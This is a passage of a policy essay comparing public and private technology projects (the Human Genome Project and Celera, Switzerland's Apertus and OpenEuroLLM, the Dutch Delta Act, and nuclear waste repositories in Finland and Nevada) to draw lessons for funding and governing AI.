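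That safeguard only works if the government remains willing to refuse. Under Bostrom's model, influential people have a financial reason to oppose nationalisation, but they would also lose money if a regulator stopped the company from training its next AI system. Pension funds would hold shares too, so many ordinary voters would have the same interest. The government would keep the legal power to order the company to stop, but it would face more opposition as the company sold shares to more people.

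## The Human Genome Project and publicly funded AI models

A government can also develop a technology itself while private firms develop the same one. The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, had a private competitor from 1998, when the American company Celera set out to do the same work faster. Economists have since measured how Celera's restrictions on its data affected later research. Private companies also develop AI models alongside publicly funded ones such as Switzerland's Apertus, but the public projects started later and with far less money.

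### The public project and the Bermuda rules

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, which scientists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Sequencing a genome means finding the order of these letters, and the human genome has about three billion of them. The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 under two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost about $3 billion. Congress approved the American share of the funding each year, as it did for Apollo and the Super Collider, but the project never needed more than a few hundred million dollars in any year. It also produced maps and sequences that scientists could use straight away, so members of Congress had less reason to end it than they had with the Super Collider's unfinished tunnel.

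Twenty laboratories in six countries eventually did the sequencing. American laboratories did more than half, and the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, England, did almost a third, mostly with money from the Wellcome Trust, a charity. Laboratories in France, Germany, Japan and China did the rest. Each laboratory took particular chromosomes or regions, and each country's funders paid for their own share, so the participants didn't need a treaty or voting formula like those of CERN and Intelsat. The project had public aims and mostly public money, but voters had no control over the charity that paid for a large part of it.

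The laboratories needed a rule about data because each could have withheld its sequences for its own research. In 1996 the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. American policy until then had allowed six months. Scientists rather than legislators wrote this rule, the most important of the public project, two years before they had a commercial rival. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, cites the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg's view that the Bermuda rules were also meant to discourage gene patents. The American genome institute issued its own policy on intellectual property in April 1996, according to *Fellowships, Grants, & Awards*, a notice inviting research proposals.

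### Celera's faster method

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a manufacturer of sequencing machines announced the company that became Celera. They planned to sequence the human genome within three years for roughly $300 million, a tenth of the public project's budget. The public laboratories were then eight years into their project and had finished less than a tenth of the sequence.

Part of Celera's advantage was its method. The public laboratories first divided the genome into overlapping pieces of about 150,000 letters and worked out where each piece belonged. They then broke up each piece, read the fragments and put them back in order. Celera skipped the mapping step. It broke the whole genome into millions of random fragments, read them, and used computers to reassemble everything at once by matching overlaps. This "shotgun" approach saved a great deal of preparation, but repeated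 stretches of DNA could cause errors in the reassembly.

*Academic medical centers as innovation ecosystems*, an article on medical research, describes the race between the public project and Celera as a kind of controlled experiment comparing open and proprietary innovation, but the experiment was poorly controlled. The article traces the shotgun strategy to two academic researchers and credits the public project with prompting Celera's creation and much of the technology that both sides used. Celera could also download the public laboratories' data every day and use them in its own assembly, while the laboratories had no such access to Celera's data. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera could not have assembled its draft without their data, which Celera's scientists denied. Nobody can therefore say how well Celera would have done alone.

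Celera's entry changed the public timetable. The Wellcome Trust raised its funding for the Sanger Centre within days of the announcement. The project's leaders moved their completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a draft before then. Williams reports that many observers attributed the faster schedule to Celera. To meet the new schedule, the leaders put off their goal of a near-perfect sequence and tried to get most of the genome into the public domain as soon as possible.

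On 14 March 2000 President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that scientists everywhere should have free access to raw genome data, and Celera's shares fell by about a fifth that day. On 26 June Clinton presented the race as a shared success. He appeared at the White House with Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American public effort, and announced that both sides had a working draft, though neither had finished. They published their drafts in separate journals in February 2001, and Celera stopped sequencing. The public laboratories continued until April 2003, when they declared the work complete at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

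### Research on Celera's genes

From 2001, Celera let anyone view its data on a website or order a free copy on disc, but companies had to pay substantial fees to use the data and negotiate a licence for any resulting product. The restriction on each gene ended once the public laboratories had sequenced it too. This took two years at most, and companies knew in advance that it would happen.

Williams wanted to know whether such a short restriction had any lasting effect. Her revised study, completed in 2013, covers 27,882 genes. Celera had held 1,682 of them, about 6 percent, under its terms for a time. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers from 2001 to 2009 that examined its link to a disease or another trait. She also recorded whether scientists had established such a link, how firmly they had done so, and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on the gene by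 2009.

Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers each, while other genes sequenced in the same year averaged 2.1. About 3 percent of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

Celera's terms might not have caused these gaps, since the public laboratories might have sequenced the most promising genes first and left the less promising ones to Celera. Williams therefore ran two further tests. In one, she followed the same genes over time to see whether research on them increased once Celera's restriction ended. In the other, she compared Celera's genes that became public early with those that became public late. This comparison was much fairer, because a gene's apparent promise did not predict when the public laboratories would reach it within that group. Across her tests, she estimated that Celera's terms had reduced later research and product development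 by about 20 to 30 percent, somewhat less than the raw figures would suggest.

She also cites a similar result for mice. When DuPont's restrictions on certain genetically engineered mice ended, citations to papers on those mice rose by 20 to 40 percent relative to papers on unaffected mice.

The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. If the company's challenge brought the whole sequence forward by two years, research on every gene could start sooner, and that gain may have outweighed the research lost on 6 percent of them. Williams suggests that someone could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its data. The company would still have had a reason to enter the race, and other firms would not have had to negotiate for access to the data.

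### Why gene patents had less effect

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that the many patents granted on gene sequences had not held up research, although Williams's earlier result had seemed to confirm fears that they did. They linked the exact sequences in successful and unsuccessful United States patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Simply comparing patented genes with unpatented ones would have been misleading, because the patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented.

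They dealt with this in two ways. First, they compared genes in applications the office granted with genes in applications it refused. Second, they used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which gives similar applications different chances of success. Both methods suggested that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later innovation.

Both findings can be right, because a patent and Celera's contract restrict different things. A patent applicant has to publish the invention, so other researchers can read it and start work. The owner must then notice the infringement and decide whether a lawsuit is worth the cost, and many university laboratories carry on regardless. Celera controlled the use of the data, so a firm had to accept its terms before starting, and a firm that has not yet spent anything on a project can easily drop it. Patents can also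 do serious harm in particular cases even if their average effect is close to zero. Myriad Genetics used patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other laboratories from offering tests, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA.

Private AI is more like Celera's database than like a patent, because customers use a closed model through the developer's system, under terms that the developer sets and can change. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. The parallel with Celera suggests that such terms could discourage some later work even if they last only a short time. The parallel is weaker in one way, because a firm that dislikes OpenAI's terms can often use another company's model, while Celera was the only source for those genes until the public laboratories caught up.

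### The argument for public AI

Many of those other models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Fully open models also come with their training data, code and methods. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing models is not enough to give the public lasting access to AI.

Tan and colleagues first distinguish AI from ordinary open-source software. A volunteer can improve a web browser on a home computer, but training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running it for many users also costs money every day. Companies with popular products learn from their users' questions and corrections, while developers of open models rarely see such data because their models run on many separate systems. Most of the popular open models therefore come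 from rich companies, which can stop publishing them. Tan and colleagues write that Llama 4 was reportedly the last of Meta's Llama models, and that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its Qwen Code tool in April 2026.

Some proponents of public AI want public money to pay for the whole life of a model, including the computers that run it after training, and they want institutions such as universities, national laboratories and nonprofits to maintain it. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, already provides part of this, using donated computing power from several countries to let people use public models for free.

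Tan and colleagues accept as valid the concern that governments are slow, manage technology badly and may end up serving private interests. They answer that public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, and that bodies such as CERN show how to resist capture by private interests. They also argue that governments could take the money they already spend on AI products and use it in ways that serve the public better, without moving money from other priorities.

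The last point is the strongest, because it lowers the cost of trying. The examples are less convincing. Hubble was launched years late with a misshapen mirror that astronauts had to correct three years later, and a complete list would include the Superconducting Super Collider, which Congress cancelled in 1993. None of the successes had to compete for customers with companies that released a better product every few months. On capture, Tan and colleagues describe no rule that would stop a public body from favouring its suppliers. They also point out that Meta and other companies would benefit if the public paid to run open models, which is a reason for a government to set conditions before it pays.

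Europe's record so far suggests a different weakness. Public supercomputers have trained separate models for Swedish, Finnish, French, Italian, Norwegian and other languages. Tan and colleagues say that splitting the available computing power among these projects left none with enough to build a frontier model.

One proposed remedy is an "Airbus for AI", in which many national organisations, each run as a public utility, would work together. This would be looser than a "CERN for AI", which would have a single laboratory. Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership that governments supported because no European aircraft maker could match Boeing alone. Since 2003, it has delivered more aircraft than Boeing in most years.

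That took three decades, along with government loans that led to a long trade dispute with the United States. Airbus could be patient because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a good design can still sell even if it arrives many years after a rival's. AI models go out of date within a year or two, and a partnership that needed ten years to catch up would have to match rivals that kept improving. Airbus also sold its aircraft for a profit, whereas an organisation that gave its models away would need public money for as long as it existed.

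### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is the largest test so far of a fully open public model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, develop it with the Swiss national supercomputing centre, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's project website. Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss state, is a strategic partner. The team published version 1.0 in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights).

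The team trained both models on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of openly available text in more than 1,800 languages, about 40 percent of it not in English. It left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to copy them, including text copied before the owners objected. It also used a training method that keeps the models from reciting their sources word for word. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as the first fully open model on this scale.

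Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so the larger model needed about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. MacAskill's treaty would ban training outside the international project only above a limit more than 100 times as high. If each chip performed 300 trillion useful operations a second, the run took about 6 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the computing would have cost roughly $12 million to $18 million. Salaries, experiments and later versions would add to this. The supercomputer also has other users, and a project leader told Swissinfo that people disagree about how much of it Apertus should get.

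Apertus was well behind the best private models from the start. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss AI company that uses the model, estimates in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The best American model two years earlier was OpenAI's GPT-4.

Version 1.5, available since July 2026, also accepts images and sound, and can reason through a problem before answering. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the smaller model follows instructions better than every other model they compared it with, including open-weight ones, but acknowledge that fully open models in general still trail open-weight ones. The larger Apertus model does much worse than open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, according to Swissinfo.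 This is partly because companies can train on material that the Swiss team's strict data rules exclude.

People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person may download a model repeatedly and never run it. The project knows of at least 70 deployments by others and more than a hundred adapted versions. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because it wanted a model whose training data it could know exactly.

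Apertus does best where its openness and languages matter. The canton of Ticino is switching to it for translating official documents, and the canton's migration office benefits most because that office handles personal papers in many languages. According to *Lia Rumantscha*, an article on the news site persoenlich.com, bilingual speakers rated version 1.5's translations from German into one form of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, at 77.1 out of 100, up from 51.8 for version 1.0. A private company would have little commercial reason to work on Romansh translation. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions but has not used it for any client, because too many of its answers went beyond the sources it was given.

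The team is training version 2.0 for release in 2027. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* (2026) reports that the new version will be the largest model the Swiss supercomputer can train. More than ten providers now offer Apertus. Since September, users of one provider, the Swiss company Proton, have been able to choose to share their anonymised chats with the researchers. This begins to fill the gap in user data that Tan and colleagues describe, although the large companies collect far more.

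### OpenEuroLLM

The European Union's main programme of this kind is OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions that began work in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million. It is also receiving more than 10 million chip-hours on public supercomputers in Italy, Finland, Germany and Spain. Renting that much computing time at the same price as before would cost another $20 million to $30 million.

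So far OpenEuroLLM has published many small models, mainly as baselines for researchers. Tan and colleagues, one of whom has funding from the project, describe the models' quality as "unremarkable" beside open-weight families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. OpenEuroLLM has more computing time than the first Apertus run needed but has so far achieved less. It received its large grant only recently, so its most important results may still be to come.

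### Public models as competitors

The Human Genome Project put pressure on Celera. It had a larger budget than the company, and its data was a perfect substitute for Celera's, since a gene has the same sequence whoever reads it. Celera could no longer charge for any gene that the public laboratories had posted. The human genome was also a fixed target, so the public side could finish even if Celera finished first.

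Public AI models have none of these advantages. Their developers spend far less than private companies do, and a model two years behind is a poor substitute for most customers. The companies keep improving their products, so a public project that caught up with today's best model would have to keep improving its own. There is no sign that any leading developer cut its prices or changed its terms because of Apertus. Open-weight models from private companies are more capable and put more pressure on the leading developers. Apertus and OpenEuroLLM mostly follow methods that others developed.

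Publicly funded models can still matter to buyers and regulators. A government with a usable model of its own can fall back on it if a foreign supplier cuts off access. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, gave this as a reason for the project. As an example, Blick cites a block on Anthropic's Claude in June 2026 because of American export controls. Apertus also gives regulators evidence that a developer can respect website owners' objections and document its data, which makes it harder for companies to claim that this is impossible. The evidence would be stronger if the model performed as well as its rivals, because companies can reply that following these rules is what holds it back.

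Public computing power has produced leading models in narrower fields. LAION, a German nonprofit, used public supercomputers to train models that link language with images or sounds. They matched or beat similar private models at release, and in January 2026 people downloaded its sound model 14 million times, compared with 6 million for a popular small Llama model. A modest public budget evidently achieves more when spent on a component that many developers need than on a general assistant that has to compete with those of the largest companies.

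A public project with enough money to put pressure on the frontier developers would probably speed up AI development, since competition from Celera led the Human Genome Project to hurry and postpone meeting its quality standard. The incomplete draft genome harmed nobody, but a public laboratory might cause harm if it released a frontier model before it had finished testing it.

The Bermuda rules, like CERN's duty to publish its results, would suit such a laboratory poorly. Few uses of a DNA sequence are harmful, whereas anyone who downloaded a frontier model could remove its safeguards. Tan and colleagues themselves warn that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because safety work needs steady funding that volunteers and small organisations lack. A public laboratory could keep its most capable models closed and let people use them under supervision, but it would then have to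 decide who got access and on what terms, as Celera did.

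## Flood defence in the Netherlands and nuclear waste in Finland and the United States

The Human Genome Project took thirteen years, so most of the people who approved it lived to see the result. Some public works take far longer. The Netherlands must hold back the sea for as long as people live there, and spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The Dutch parliament has given flood defence its own law, commissioner and fund. Finland has built a repository for its spent fuel, a few years behind the timetable its government set in 1983. The United States spent about $15 billion on a repository site in Nevada before stopping work on it.

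### The Delta Act

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level. A storm surge killed more than 1,800 people there in 1953, and the state spent the next four decades building the dams and barriers known as the Delta Works. The present programme began without a new disaster. A government committee reported on the long-term threat in 2008, and the cabinet sent parliament the first Delta Programme in September 2010, according to the Centre for Public Impact. The lower house adopted the Delta Act unanimously the following June (Dutch Water Sector, *Dutch parliament adopts unique Delta act for protection against climate change*).

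The Act created a commissioner, an annual programme and a fund. The Delta Programme's *Delta Act water safety and fresh water supply* (2011) gives its text in English. The delta commissioner serves for up to seven years and the government may reappoint him once, so one commissioner can outlast several cabinets. He drafts the programme each year, monitors its progress and brings together the provinces, municipalities and water boards. Ministers must give him the information he asks for, and he may hold no other job in water management. But he has little power of his own. He works under the minister, and the cabinet can dismiss him.

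Each year the minister sends both chambers of parliament the programme together with the fund's budget. The programme must set out measures and funding for the next six years in as much detail as possible, and in rougher outline for the following twelve. It must also state how the government took the commissioner's advice into account, so a cabinet can reject the advice only in a document that parliament debates. After the debate, the minister sends both chambers his conclusions from it, which become part of the programme.

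The Delta Fund pays for flood protection and fresh water. It gets most of its money from the infrastructure ministry's budget and carries any balance over to the next year. It is a spending account, not a sovereign wealth fund. Its planning horizon moves forward by one year every year. The Delta Programme's *What is set down in the Delta Act*, which uses older figures, gives an average of more than €1.25 billion a year until 2037, with almost 45 percent going to maintenance and overheads.

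The Delta Programme's *Evaluation of the Delta Act* (2016) reported that an independent committee had found no need to amend the Act. Wim Kuijken, the commissioner at the time, gave most of the credit to the authorities that work together in the programme. The water boards are probably the most important of these. They are regional bodies, some medieval in origin, that levy their own taxes and hold their own elections. They also pay about half the cost of strengthening the main dikes. Much of the continuity in Dutch flood defence therefore comes from institutions centuries older than the Delta Act.

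### How well the fund protects the money

The Delta Act is an ordinary law and sets no minimum for the fund, which leaves the cabinet considerable freedom over the fund's budget. In 2026 the government withheld the fund's adjustment for rising prices. It also moved about €225 million from the 2027 budget to 2026, because the year's cash no longer matched the planned work (Rijksfinanciën).

A larger change came on 16 October 2026, when the cabinet announced €18 billion extra for maintaining and renewing roads, bridges, railways and waterworks, and paused a series of construction projects. The ministry said its two infrastructure funds could not pay for everything it wanted to do, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Mega investering van 18 miljard euro voor onderhoud en vernieuwing*. The pumping station at IJmuiden, which keeps an area with four million residents dry, gets €2.3 billion. The freshwater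 part of the Delta Programme, which is meant to prevent drought, gets less money, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Kabinet wil infrastructuur weer op orde brengen met 18 miljard*. The member of parliament Kostić objected that €567 million would move from restoring large lakes and estuaries to repairing concrete. Infrastructure minister Karremans began the reply, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering* (2026), by saying that maintenance had been short of money for years.

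He has good evidence for that. *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (EenVandaag) reports that two of the country's six storm surge barriers failed to meet their legal standard in 2025. The Act requires the programme to list maintenance separately from construction, so parliament could see what each received, but the maintenance backlog still grew. The province of Zuid-Holland estimates that the fund needs about €40 billion until 2050 and has €28 billion (Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*).

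In his six-yearly review, presented in September 2026, the present commissioner, Co Verdaas, asked for much more. All Dutch authorities together spend just over €11 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP, on flood defence, fresh water and climate adaptation. Verdaas said this must at least double, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). Five weeks later the cabinet gave waterworks more money for repairs and cut the freshwater plans. The Act had guaranteed Verdaas a hearing, but the cabinet made the decision.

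This is weaker protection than one might expect from a "dedicated fund", but the American Super Collider had much less. The Dutch cabinet argued over which parts of the programme to delay, and nobody proposed to end it. Part of the reason is that nearly every Dutch voter would notice if the flood defences failed, whereas few Americans would have noticed the lack of a particle accelerator.

### A worked example: the Maeslant barrier

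Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, so the Delta Programme's planners use adaptive pathways to avoid choosing one plan for the whole century. They choose measures in advance for several possible futures, carry out those that make sense in all of them, and decide what evidence would make them switch to another. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) describes the method as committing to short-term actions within a framework that guides later ones.

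The method depends on finding the adaptation tipping point, which Haasnoot (2012) defines as the amount of change beyond which the current strategy can no longer meet its objectives. Planners express this point as an amount of sea-level rise. The date it is reached depends on how fast the sea rises, and planners can revise that date without redoing the whole analysis.

The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam has two enormous floating gates, which close the shipping channel when forecasters expect a dangerous storm surge. Its designers expected it to close about once in ten years. By law it may fail no more than once in a hundred closures. As the sea rises, weaker storms will raise the water to the closing level, so the barrier will have to close more often and will have more chances to fail.

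A simplified calculation shows how quickly the risk grows as the sea rises. On this part of the coast, a surge about 0.7 metres higher is roughly ten times rarer, so if the sea rises by *s* metres, the expected number of closures a year is about 0.1 × 10^(*s*/0.7). Multiplying this by the 1/100 chance that a closure fails gives the yearly chance that the barrier fails when needed.

| Further sea-level rise | Expected closures | Yearly chance of a failed closure |
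|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.35 metres | 1 in 3 years | 1 in 320 |
| 0.7 metres | 1 a year | 1 in 100 |
| 1 metre | Nearly 3 a year | 1 in 37 |

If the barrier fails to close, the dikes behind it can still withstand most storms, but the storms that would overwhelm them become more frequent at the same rate.

Suppose that officials will accept a failed closure once in a hundred years and no more often. The tipping point is then a rise of 0.7 metres. They can't wait until the sea reaches that level, because a replacement takes a long time to agree on, design and build. If that takes 25 years, they have to decide while the sea still has 25 years of rising left to do:

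trigger point = 0.7 metres − (25 years × yearly rise)

If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, the trigger point is a rise of 0.58 metres, which is 115 years away. At 15 millimetres a year, the trigger point is 0.33 metres, about 22 years away. A faster rise brings the decision forward both because the sea reaches any given level sooner and because officials have to act at a lower level.

These numbers are illustrative, but the Delta Programme reports an official estimate that, under the most unfavourable conditions, the barrier will need replacing in about 2065 at the earliest. With the same 25 years of preparation, the government would have to decide by 2040, and the last six-yearly review before then is due in 2038. The government could build a stronger barrier, close the channel with a dam and shipping locks, or leave it open and raise the dikes for many kilometres inland. A dam would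 give the best protection against the sea, but ships would have to queue for the locks and pumps might have to lift the river's water over the dam.

For now, the programme keeps all of these options open. Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026) calls for work on the choices that will arise when the barriers wear out, and for reserving land along all the large waters for bigger dikes. Reserving land now is much cheaper than later buying out houses built there. Verdaas wants preparations for a replacement to start now, earlier than the calculation requires.

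The method also relies on monitoring. A Signal Group of experts from the weather service, the statistics office and research institutes has watched eight indicators since 2017 and reports every year, according to the Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management*. New evidence can also move a tipping point. Planners used to think that closing the barrier often would cost the port of Rotterdam too much. A study completed in late 2024 found that closures were shorter than they had assumed, so one or more a year would not limit the barrier's useful life. Other limits, such as reliability, now matter more.

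No law forces the government to act when the sea reaches a trigger point. Earlier choices can also make a pathway hard to leave. *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms* attributes the slow pace of adaptation on the Dutch coast to such lock-ins. For example, each new district behind a dike gives more voters a reason to demand a higher dike, even where moving would eventually be cheaper.

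A government could write similar pathways for AI, with measures ready for when models reach a given level of danger. This would be harder than planning for floods. Sea level rises a few millimetres a year, and everyone accepts the gauge. AI has no such gauge, and in 2026 the pace of its progress surprised even specialist forecasters. If AI progresses quickly and a new agency takes years to set up, the trigger point given by the formula may already have passed. Choosing the measures in advance would still help by shortening the time between the decision and its effect.

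### Onkalo

Finland began planning for nuclear waste soon after its first reactors started up in the late 1970s. In 1983 the government adopted a timetable under which the industry would choose a site by the end of 2000 and begin disposal in about 2020. Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, a disposal facility could be built only if the host municipality agreed, the cabinet found that the project served the overall good of society, and parliament approved the cabinet's decision, which it could not amend. Neither the cabinet nor parliament could overrule a municipality's refusal.

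One of the two power companies sent its spent fuel to the Soviet Union, and later Russia, until a 1994 amendment ended such exports. The companies then set up a joint firm, Posiva, to find a site for all their fuel. Posiva studied four places in detail and chose Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki that already had two reactors. Eurajoki had once opposed hosting a repository, but its council changed its position in the 1990s and negotiated for benefits, including a loan for a new old people's home, on top of the property tax the municipality would receive. In January 2000 the council voted 20 to 7 in favour. The cabinet approved the plan that December, and parliament ratified it by 159 votes to 3 on 18 May 2001.

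The companies pay for disposal in advance. Each year the authorities estimate the cost of dealing with all the waste that exists so far, and the State Nuclear Waste Management Fund, which is outside the government's budget, must hold that amount or have security for it, so the money would be available even if a company went bankrupt. Completing part of the work lowers the companies' remaining liability, and the fund then pays the surplus back to them. They may also borrow part of the money if they provide security. Posiva, which the companies own, does not need a yearly vote in parliament to fund its work.

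Excavation of the Onkalo repository began in 2004. The plan is to seal spent fuel in copper canisters, surround each with clay, and place them in bedrock more than 400 metres down. Posiva received a construction licence in 2015, applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021, and began a trial run in August 2024 with canisters that held no spent fuel. The government cannot grant the operating licence until the nuclear safety authority gives its opinion. The ministry wanted that opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline twice, by a year each time. At the start of 2026 the repository was almost complete but held no spent fuel, so disposal was at least six years late. The companies plan to keep filling Onkalo for about a century before they seal it.

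### Yucca Mountain

The United States also started with a careful plan. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to compare several sites and plan for two repositories, which most people expected to be one in the West and one in the East. Power companies paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity into a Nuclear Waste Fund and passed this cost on to their customers. In return, the department was to begin taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. A state could veto a site within its borders, but a simple majority in each chamber of Congress could override the veto.

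In 1986 President Reagan approved three sites for detailed study, in Nevada, Texas and Washington state, and the Department of Energy suspended its search in the East. In December 1987, to save money, Congress passed a law that ended the comparison and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevadans still call it the "Screw Nevada bill". At the time, the Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington state, while Nevada had two representatives.

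President George W. Bush recommended the site in 2002, and Nevada's governor vetoed it in April. The House overrode the veto by 306 to 117 and the Senate by 60 to 39. The department applied for a licence in 2008. By then Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had fought the project for two decades, led the Senate majority, and Barack Obama had promised to stop the project. Obama's administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress provided no more money after that fiscal year. In 2013 a court ordered the regulator to continue its review with the little money it had left. The regulator's staff then found that the design met most safety requirements but that the department lacked the necessary rights to land and water. In his first term, President Trump asked for money to restart the licensing, but Congress refused, and he gave up in 2020.

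The fund kept growing. The companies' payments went to the Treasury, and the department could spend them only if Congress appropriated them each year. In 2013 a federal appeals court told the department to stop charging for a repository it no longer planned to build, and the fee fell to zero in May 2014. The balance, with interest, is now more than $40 billion. The government has also paid the companies more than $10 billion in damages for missing the 1998 deadline. Taxpayers cover these damages because courts have ruled that the waste fund may not pay for the government's breach of contract. The waste remains at more than 70 sites around the country.

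### What explains the difference

| | Finland | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Planned start of disposal | About 2020 | 1998 |
| Sites studied in detail | Four | One, after 1987 |
| Effect of a local veto | Final | Congress can override it |
| Builder | The power companies' joint firm | Department of Energy |
| Access to the money | Fund outside the state budget | Yearly vote by Congress |
| Legislature's approval | 159 to 3 in 2001 | 306 to 117 and 60 to 39 in 2002 |

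Local consent is the most popular explanation for why Finland's nuclear waste repository went ahead and the American one did not. Eurajoki agreed to host the Finnish repository when it had the right to refuse, while Nevada objected and was overruled. Consent-based siting has become the standard view since an official American commission recommended it in 2012. Sweden and Canada have both chosen sites with the agreement of local communities, which supports this explanation.

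The Finnish case is harder to interpret, however, because Posiva chose a place where people already worked at a nuclear plant. A town without one might have given a very different answer. Nevada has no nuclear power stations, and for years the government assured residents that fallout from the old weapons test site there would not harm them. Nye County, where Yucca Mountain stands, has supported finishing the licence review. If the county had held the only veto, as Eurajoki did, the project might have gone ahead. The result therefore depends partly on whose consent the law requires, and a small community that receives the jobs and taxes is easier to persuade than a whole state.

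The loss of funding explains how the American project ended better than it explains why. The United States collected far more than Finland did, and Yucca Mountain had enough money for more than twenty years, but Congress could keep the money without spending it. If an independent company had held the fund, it could have continued with the licence application after 2010, although it would still have needed land and water that Nevada was determined to withhold. The American fund is a warning to anyone who proposes a special tax for a public AI project, as Leader does, because the tax protects the project only if the law also lets the project spend the proceeds.

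Both countries had timetables, so having one was not enough. Finland allowed 37 years from the decision to the first disposal, and the United States allowed 15. The US Department of Energy fell behind almost immediately, which gave Congress a reason to cut short the comparison of sites in 1987. Finland's timetable included a long period for comparing sites before the companies had to choose one. They chose on time but missed the date for the first disposal.

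Finland's political system probably helped too. Coalitions of several parties govern the country, so a new cabinet usually includes some parties that approved the previous cabinet's plans. In the United States, a single senator in the right position and a president who needed a swing state could stop a project that both chambers had approved. But the American constitution does not make a repository impossible. A different one, for waste from nuclear weapons, opened in 1999 deep in the salt beds near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Local leaders had asked for it, and the state obtained real power to regulate it.

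A country's size also affects how hard it is to find a site for nuclear waste. Finland had two waste producers and one small stock of spent fuel. In the United States, dozens of companies in more than thirty states wanted the waste to go somewhere else, and a majority could always agree on a state other than their own. But a large country also has more places to choose from, and Canada, which is both large and federal, found a willing host in 2024.

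A comparison of Finland and the United States alone cannot separate these causes, because the two countries differ in all of them, as well as in geology and public trust in the authorities. Writers tend to choose Onkalo as an example because it succeeded, though nobody will know for a very long time whether it has kept the waste in. The evidence is stronger for consent than for the other causes, because Carlsbad, Sweden and Canada share it despite differing in size and political system. Even so, consent seems to work best where the host gains something, can bargain over the terms and has years to decide.

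It would be hard to identify the host whose consent is needed for AI. A town might want a data centre for the taxes, but it can't consent on behalf of everyone else who would be at risk from a dangerous model trained there. The Finnish payment rule would be easier to apply to AI. A legislature could require AI companies to pay in advance for guarding and testing their most capable models. The money would go into a fund that an inspectorate could use without a yearly vote, so the work would continue if a company failed.

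### Binding later voters

Commitment devices weaken later voters' democratic control. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "to the living", and calculated that every law should expire after 19 years, because by then most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead. Voters in 2060 will have their own priorities, and if voters in 2026 can commit money and rule out choices for them, the later voters will have less self-government than the earlier ones. The people who make such arrangements may also be wrong, and a fund that nobody can redirect will keep financing the mistake.

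One answer is that doing nothing also binds later voters. If the Dutch let houses fill the land beside their dikes, their grandchildren will find it much harder to widen the dikes. The waste at American power stations is a burden that people who used the electricity have left to people who did not. This is a reason to make some decision, but not to protect a particular one from change.

Reversible stages and scheduled reviews provide a better answer. Finland's project needed separate approvals for the principle, the construction and the operation, spread over more than twenty years, and the authorities could have stopped it at each stage. The Dutch review their course every six years. For the latest review, they sorted decisions into those needed now, those that could wait until the next review and those that could wait longer, according to the Delta Programme's *The approach*. Neither country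 entrenched its plan in the constitution. Later voters can change the law in the ordinary way, and the commitment is mainly a requirement that they do so openly and after hearing the evidence.

The American case shows what can happen without that. Congress has never repealed the 1987 law, so Yucca Mountain is still the only site that the department may develop as a repository for commercial spent fuel. Later majorities have refused to fund the site but have not chosen another. Opponents can therefore stop the project every year without proposing anything better.

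Reversibility has limits. French law requires France's planned repository to remain reversible for at least a century, but people must guard and maintain an open repository, and burial is meant to spare later generations that work. After Onkalo is sealed, engineers could still dig up the canisters, though at great expense. Frequent reviews also give opponents regular chances to end a good project, as annual appropriations do. A six-year interval reduces that risk while still giving most voters a say several times in their lives.

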